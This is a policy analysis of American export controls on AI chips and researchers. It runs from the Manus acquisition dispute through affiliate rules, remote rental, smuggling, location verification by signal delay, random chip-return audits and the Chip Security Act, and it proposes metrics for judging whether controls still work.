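The case of Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports, alarmed Beijing. A start-up called Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025 from offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In December, Meta bought the company for $2 billion.

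On paper, Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean one. Chinese state media said the start-up had shed its Chinese origins to escape regulation. By the end of March 2026, Chinese authorities had barred the founder, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April, regulators ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and in August Manus announced its return to independent operations (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

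Beijing then regained more than it had formally lost. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that Tencent and other investors bought Meta's shares in Manus, and that Manus raised more than $500 million in October at a $4 billion valuation. Its owners are now mainly Chinese. It advertised 17 jobs that day, all in Beijing. According to the newspaper's sources, the overseas headquarters is still in Singapore, and Xiao and Ji can travel again.

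Beijing could still put pressure on the company after it moved. It could hold up the deal by detaining two people, and the investors had other business in China to consider. A founder who had stayed abroad, with foreign investors and no close family in China, would have been much harder to pressure.

Meta also owned Manus for more than seven months. Cancelling the sale returned the shares, and Manus promised to delete some users' data, but neither step removes anything Meta's engineers learned from their new colleagues. How much they learned is not public.

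### AI systems as replacement researchers

A company that cannot hire enough people can now give some of the work to AI agents. Border controls cannot stop a Chinese company from using an open-weight model, although these models are still less dependable than closed ones on long tasks.

Suppose AI does a share *s* of a research team's work, and people do the rest. Then

output per researcher = 1 / (1 − *s*) times the old level

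If AI does half the work, a team that has lost half its people can produce as much as before. If it does 90%, ten people can do the work of 100. These estimates are upper limits because they assume that setting and checking the AI's tasks takes no extra time.

Replacing researchers with AI agents requires chips, and economists disagree about how far computing can replace researchers. A Chinese developer that shifts work from people to agents needs more chips, which American controls already make scarce. A talent limit and a chip limit are therefore harder to get around together than either would be alone. An American company that loses a researcher to the visa fee has an easier time, because it can buy more computing.

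AI agents will probably replace know-how less evenly than they replace labour. Much of an AI company's experience is in code and records of past experiments, which an agent can read. The tricks that keep a chip plant running are more often unwritten knowledge held by engineers, and an agent cannot learn them until somebody writes them down or measures them.

As agents take over routine work, the work left to people becomes the bottleneck. In the example with 90% of the work automated, losing one of the ten people reduces output by as much as losing ten people did before. A visa refusal or travel ban aimed at a few leading researchers could then do more damage than it does today, at least until AI can do their work too.

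## Which designs are hard to get around?

Visa fees and travel bans are easy to get around when the work can cross borders without the worker. Chip controls have had similar gaps, and American officials have revised them repeatedly since 2022. Each revision made substitution harder in some way but also had a drawback.

### What the rule measures

If a rule names a product, the manufacturer can sell a slightly different one, so American rules limit a chip's performance instead. Performance limits work better when what they restrict is close to what buyers want the chip for. The H800 and then the H20 stayed within the limits because each was weak in one respect, but both were still good at work that buyers wanted. The January 2026 licensing policy for China sets ceilings on both arithmetic and memory speed, which makes it harder to design a chip that stays under the limits and still works well.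 Engineers will still design up to the ceilings, and limits strict enough to cover every useful chip will also restrict some that people buy for games or film editing.

In January 2025, after TSMC made dies that ended up with Huawei, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof for chip factories. When a designer without American approval orders an advanced logic chip, the factory must presume it is a restricted data-centre chip unless specified evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. A front company therefore gains less by keeping quiet about a chip's purpose. But honest designers of phone chips have more to prove, and some may move their orders to Chinese factories. TSMC would then lose business, though SMIC could have less capacity left for Huawei's AI chips.

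Controls also last longer when few companies can make the restricted input. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, and it has never delivered one to China because it lacks a Dutch licence. ASML bears much of the cost in lost sales. The main objection is that the ban gives China a strong reason to build its own machine, but even the Chinese government's target for making a working chip with the Shenzhen prototype was 2028. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck, although the H200 licences let some of it into China inside finished chips.

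### Suppliers in other countries

The American controls of October 2022 covered chipmaking machines as well as chips, but Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines. Japan began restricting 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for more of ASML's machines that September. Chinese factories therefore had most of a year to stock up. In the third quarter of 2023, 46% of ASML's machine sales were to China. ASML said that it was filling old orders, so stockpiling may not explain the whole share.

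The last suppliers to join a ban add most of the harm, so Washington has a strong reason to pursue the remaining sellers. The proposed MATCH Act is one of three export bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), lawmakers want to stop companies such as Nvidia and ASML from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

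The United States can also act without its allies' agreement. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. The November rule kept the worldwide reach of the version that covers advanced chips. Acting alone is quicker than negotiating, but allied governments may resent it and enforce the restrictions less carefully than their own. Their companies also lose sales because of a policy they did not choose.

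### Owners instead of addresses

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS then issued the affiliates rule, which applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, so a listed company could no longer avoid them by registering a new subsidiary in Singapore.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. China announced that it would also extend its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension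 of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

Ownership tests still apply to AI chips specifically, because the November rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. As a result, sellers have to investigate more customers, and ownership records are sometimes secret or false. An ownership test also misses a front company owned by a friendly businessman. TSMC would have had to ask who was going to use the chips in order to catch the front companies that Huawei allegedly bought through.

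### Adding up what a buyer has

A limit on each sale does little if the buyer can make many purchases. The November rule therefore adds up the computing power in linked data centres, and the H200 policy caps total shipments to China. But a company can still rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. To prevent this, officials would have to add up all the computing power each final user has, whoever supplied it.

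Nobody keeps such a total. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest a central register of chips and their owners, which BIS could compare with sales records. The register would need to include resales in other countries to be complete, and they doubt that every government would cooperate. Companies may also object to giving a foreign agency a list of their equipment.

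### Closing the neighbouring routes

When a rule blocks one product, buyers move to its nearest substitute, so officials should restrict both on the same day. The November rule did this in part. It put limits on sales to five countries that smugglers might use and on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, but not on data centres in the United States that do the same.

Short notice prevents stockpiling of the kind seen in December 2024, when buyers rushed to get high-bandwidth memory. BIS released the November rule on 15 November 2026 and put it into effect four days later, before asking for public comments. It will accept them until 19 January 2027. But short notice also means that companies have to obey a rule while officials are still finding its mistakes. Sellers and banks pulled back further than the rule required, partly because they were unsure what it meant.

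Rules also need a date for review, since chips and algorithms keep improving. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills, would ban sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. A minimum term makes it harder to trade the ban away in negotiations, as has happened with the affiliates rule. Lobbyists and Chinese buyers might wait for the term to end, but buyers who did so would fall behind. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for the world's computing capacity, a buyer that added nothing for 18 months would see everyone else's total grow about fourfold.

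### What closing one route can achieve

ChinaTalk's median estimate of the foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely is 1,026,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), out of about 2.8 million from all sources. Suppose a rule ended all of this remote use and the companies recovered 60% of the computing in other ways. The net reduction would be

1,026,000 × (1 − 0.6) = 410,400 H100e

This is about 14% of the total. The next table gives the same calculation for other displacement rates. Its last column shows how long Chinese companies would take to regain their old total at 2.6-fold annual growth, calculated as −ln(1 − share removed) / ln(2.6).

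| Displacement rate | H100e removed | Share of total | Time to regain the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,026,000 | 36% | 5.6 months |
| 30% | 718,000 | 25% | 3.7 months |
| 60% | 410,000 | 14% | 2 months |
| 90% | 103,000 | 4% | 2 weeks |

These are national averages. A developer that trains mainly on rented chips would lose far more than 14% of its computing, and one that owns its chips might lose nothing. The size of the channel is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's range is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, so a 60% displacement rate would give a reduction of 240,000 to 720,000 H100e.

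The 60% is an assumption, and it looks high for the first year. To reach it, Chinese companies would have to find about 616,000 H100e elsewhere. That is more than Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025, and Huawei cannot easily make up the difference because it is short of memory. So most of the recovery would probably have to come through routes the American government still allows, such as data centres in the United States or licences from BIS. Beijing could also admit the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, but only those it would have kept out without the American rule should count as displacement.

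BIS could soon have better evidence. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit now need a licence, and their applications would give officials a count of existing rentals, though it would miss providers that drop those customers or ignore the rule. BIS could also ask American cloud companies how much computing Chinese customers used before and after November. A sharp rise would suggest a high displacement rate, particularly if it came from companies that had just lost foreign contracts. To estimate how much use would have changed anyway, researchers could compare customers just above the limit with those just below it, as Egorov and colleagues compared banned and permitted imports in Russia.

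### Locating a chip by signal delay

Most of these designs fail if a buyer can secretly send the chips somewhere else. Tao Burga of IFP, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export.

A server at a known place could find out by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which they can use to sign the reply and prove which chip sent it. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

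maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company says a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore sends it a message and gets a reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make the signal travel faster than light does in fibre.

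In practice, ordinary internet routes are indirect and often busy, so the server has to allow extra time for legitimate replies. A smuggler with a direct fibre connection can use that extra time to cover a longer distance. If chips that really are in Malaysia sometimes take 30 milliseconds to reply, the server cannot reject the chip in Shenzhen on timing alone when its reply arrives within 30 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near countries with a high risk of smuggling, which shortens the routes that legitimate replies take. They also warn that an attacker who controls one of the servers can falsify its measurements.

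The system would cost little for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $12.5 million in less than 20 minutes. Engineers have already made a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. However, Rajaraman and colleagues point out that Nvidia's current monitoring software is optional and that a data centre's operator can disable or remove it.

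The check works only after someone has installed and connected the chip. If a smuggler diverts a chip on its way from the factory, it will never reply. The missing reply is still useful, because officials can ask the buyer where the chip is. If the chips sold to Megaspeed had been required to report regularly, officials might have noticed tens of thousands of missing chips much earlier. But a chip that doesn't reply could also be broken or in storage, so someone has to investigate.

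A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. If a data centre in Malaysia rents its chips to a Chinese company, the check will still correctly place them in Malaysia.

### Other checks that could work soon

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that they think governments or companies could introduce in about a year. Several are already in use.

| Method | Effectiveness, in their rating | Main weakness |
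|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge them |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Expensive, and staff can prepare fake equipment |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | AI can produce a convincing false video |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back | High | Needs a register of chips and secure storage |
| Timing signals | High | Cannot see chips before installation |
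| Checking customers' identities | Medium | Does not follow the chip after the sale |
| Auditing how much computing cloud companies provide | Medium | Needs access to their records |

The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared fake servers for an inspection, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the machines run, examine the labels for tampering, and confirm the identities of the staff who show them around. A signed reply from a working chip would be stronger proof than a serial number on a sticker.

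Random return requests apply a similar idea. BIS would choose serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or another approved office nearby. If a fraction *f* of the owner's chips is missing and officials ask for *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If officials requested ten chips at random from a company like Megaspeed, with more than a third of its chips unaccounted for, they would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be about 10%, and officials would need 300 requests to raise it to 95%. Data centres already replace faulty chips regularly, so a few extra removals should not disrupt them much. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might bring back a single chip before a 48-hour deadline, but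 bringing back hundreds would be much harder.

Researchers disagree about some of the ratings. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, prefers signal timing to video inspections and mailing chips back. It recommends a central system, with physical inspections to follow up on leads, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". CSET warns that supporters have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It expects signal timing to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it.

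Somebody would have to follow up on those leads, but BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald do not think this would solve the problem. They want BIS to accredit private auditors, a system that does not yet exist. They also caution against relying only on visits to declared sites. International inspectors did that in Iraq before 1991 and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

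### What new hardware could add

Hardware could make checks harder to disable. Rajaraman and colleagues have designed a system in which a 5G radio sits in the same package as the chip, so that replies to checks do not pass through the owner's computers. A licensed phone company would run a small private network at each data centre. After each successful check, the chip would get permission to work for a limited time. If its owner moved it or blocked the signal, the permission would run out and the chip would stop.

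In simulations, honest replies varied by only 2.6 milliseconds, which would hide a fibre connection of about 260 kilometres. The system rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away, while ordinary 5G could reject them all only when they came from 2,000 kilometres away. The system tolerated occasional late replies, flagging a chip only after nine misses in 1,000 checks. But nobody has built it yet, and each simulation had one chip on the network, whereas a real data centre could have thousands.

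Other engineers want chips to count their own operations, which could help enforce a limit on training. Ansari describes a proposal to put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each of which would deduct from a usage allowance as the chip worked. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the number on an H100. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, so an owner could falsify them.

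Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such a system, and another 4 years to spread it widely enough. If work started now, that would be done between 2032 and the end of 2034. The countries that control chip manufacturing may have lost some of their power over buyers by then. Ansari argues that engineers should at least aim for chips that reveal tampering, because making chips that no government could tamper with is much harder.

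Foreign buyers may refuse chips that someone else can switch off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips. A check that only reports location is less threatening, but buyers may suspect that a shutdown feature will follow. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* mentions remotely disabling or slowing chips as something regulators might do in the future.

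### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require safeguards of this kind on exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The Business Times reports that the House has included it in the final version of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and that Congress could pass the bill within days. The Senate and the president also have to approve it. Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a different export measure from the previous year's defence bill.

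The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The department can choose signal timing, but it could also choose inspections or statements by the companies themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a blogger with no legal background, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections and does not say they must be a surprise. An owner who knows the date can borrow or fake the missing equipment. The department could fix this by requiring random inspections.

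The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible for the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

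### Why not control everything?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to close the routes that narrow rules leave open by covering most of the world. It put few restrictions on 18 close allies and kept strict limits on countries under American arms embargoes. It capped most other countries at 790 million TPP (total processing performance) each until the end of 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s, although some buyers could qualify for exceptions. A smuggler would have gained less by moving from Malaysia to India, since both had a cap.

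The same breadth angered countries that had done nothing wrong. Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the European Union, were in the capped group, while Germany and France were not. Chip companies expected to lose sales around the world. Amid protests from allies and industry, the Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone had to comply.

A broad rule can therefore achieve less than a narrow one that lasts longer. In an invented example, a narrow rule removes a net 400,000 H100e for five years, while a broad one removes a net 800,000 for only two. The narrow rule then removes 2 million H100e-years and the broad one 1.6 million. The broad rule would do better if it lasted more than two and a half years, so its supporters need a reason to think it would.

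Since 2022, BIS has mostly widened narrow rules after buyers found a way round them. This limits protests, but it leaves each route open until officials notice it and agree on a response, which took a year for the A800 and H800. The November 2026 rule is broader than most of its predecessors. It is still much narrower than the Diffusion Rule, because the new rule adds licence requirements for only five countries and exempts American companies there. Whether the new rule is narrow enough to last will depend partly on how many licences BIS grants.

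### Charging, watching or waiting

A government can also allow sales but charge for them. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. Critics questioned whether the deal was legal, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. The H200 policy replaced it with a 25% tariff. That adds less to the price than smuggling does, since smuggled chips reportedly cost 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Buyers who can get a licence therefore have a reason to stop smuggling, and officials learn who they are. But paying a tariff does not stop a company from using its chips for military work, and a government that earns money from every sale may approve too many.

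Access can instead depend on good behaviour. Under an American programme for approved data centres, operators can import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, Avellar and Grunewald note, they must keep an inventory and report to BIS twice a year. An honest operator gets chips faster and has a lot to lose by cheating. The programme is less useful for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

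Officials can also let trade continue and monitor it. American authorities reportedly hid location trackers in selected shipments of servers (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Monitoring annoys fewer customers than a ban and can reveal smuggling networks that a ban would make harder to find. Monitoring alone does not stop anyone from training a model, so the government has to be ready to act on what it learns.

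Governments can also accept that most controls only cause delays, and plan in advance how to use the time. A six-month delay in the spread of a hacking model is useful if software companies have people ready to fix the flaws it can find. A delay of several years in China's chip production could give engineers time to put location checks or operation counters into the chips that most of the world still buys. If the country imposing a control has no such plan, the restricted country may use the time better, by training its own engineers and building its own factories.

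### Telling delay from failure

Officials can judge a control fairly only if they know what the restricted buyers pay, how long they wait and how well their substitutes work. Officials should record this before the rule takes effect.

| What to measure | Sign that the control still hurts | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Price premium | Buyers pay far more for restricted chips than buyers elsewhere do | Chinese demand grows faster than supply |
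| Time lost | New data centres and models arrive later relative to foreign rivals | Engineering problems or a change of plan |
| Quality lost | Substitutes use more power, fail more often or take longer to finish the same job | A new design that has not matured yet |

The price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that buyers could not easily get enough of them. But Beijing was also restricting imports, so American controls do not explain the whole increase. If the premium disappeared while more chips became available, that would be a clear warning that the control had stopped working. If it disappeared because buyers had switched to good Chinese chips, officials would need to find another bottleneck or drop the control.

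A delay can set a buyer back even if it eventually gets everything. If its competitors' computing grows 2.6-fold a year, a company whose chips arrive a year late has 38% of the computing it needs to keep up. The displacement rate doesn't count this loss, though causing it may have been the government's whole aim.

Quality is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, because companies seldom publish their failures. DeepSeek's trouble training on Huawei's chips is an exception. If any developer trains a leading model on those chips in about the same time and at about the same cost as on Nvidia's, the controls on finished chips will have lost most of their effect on training.
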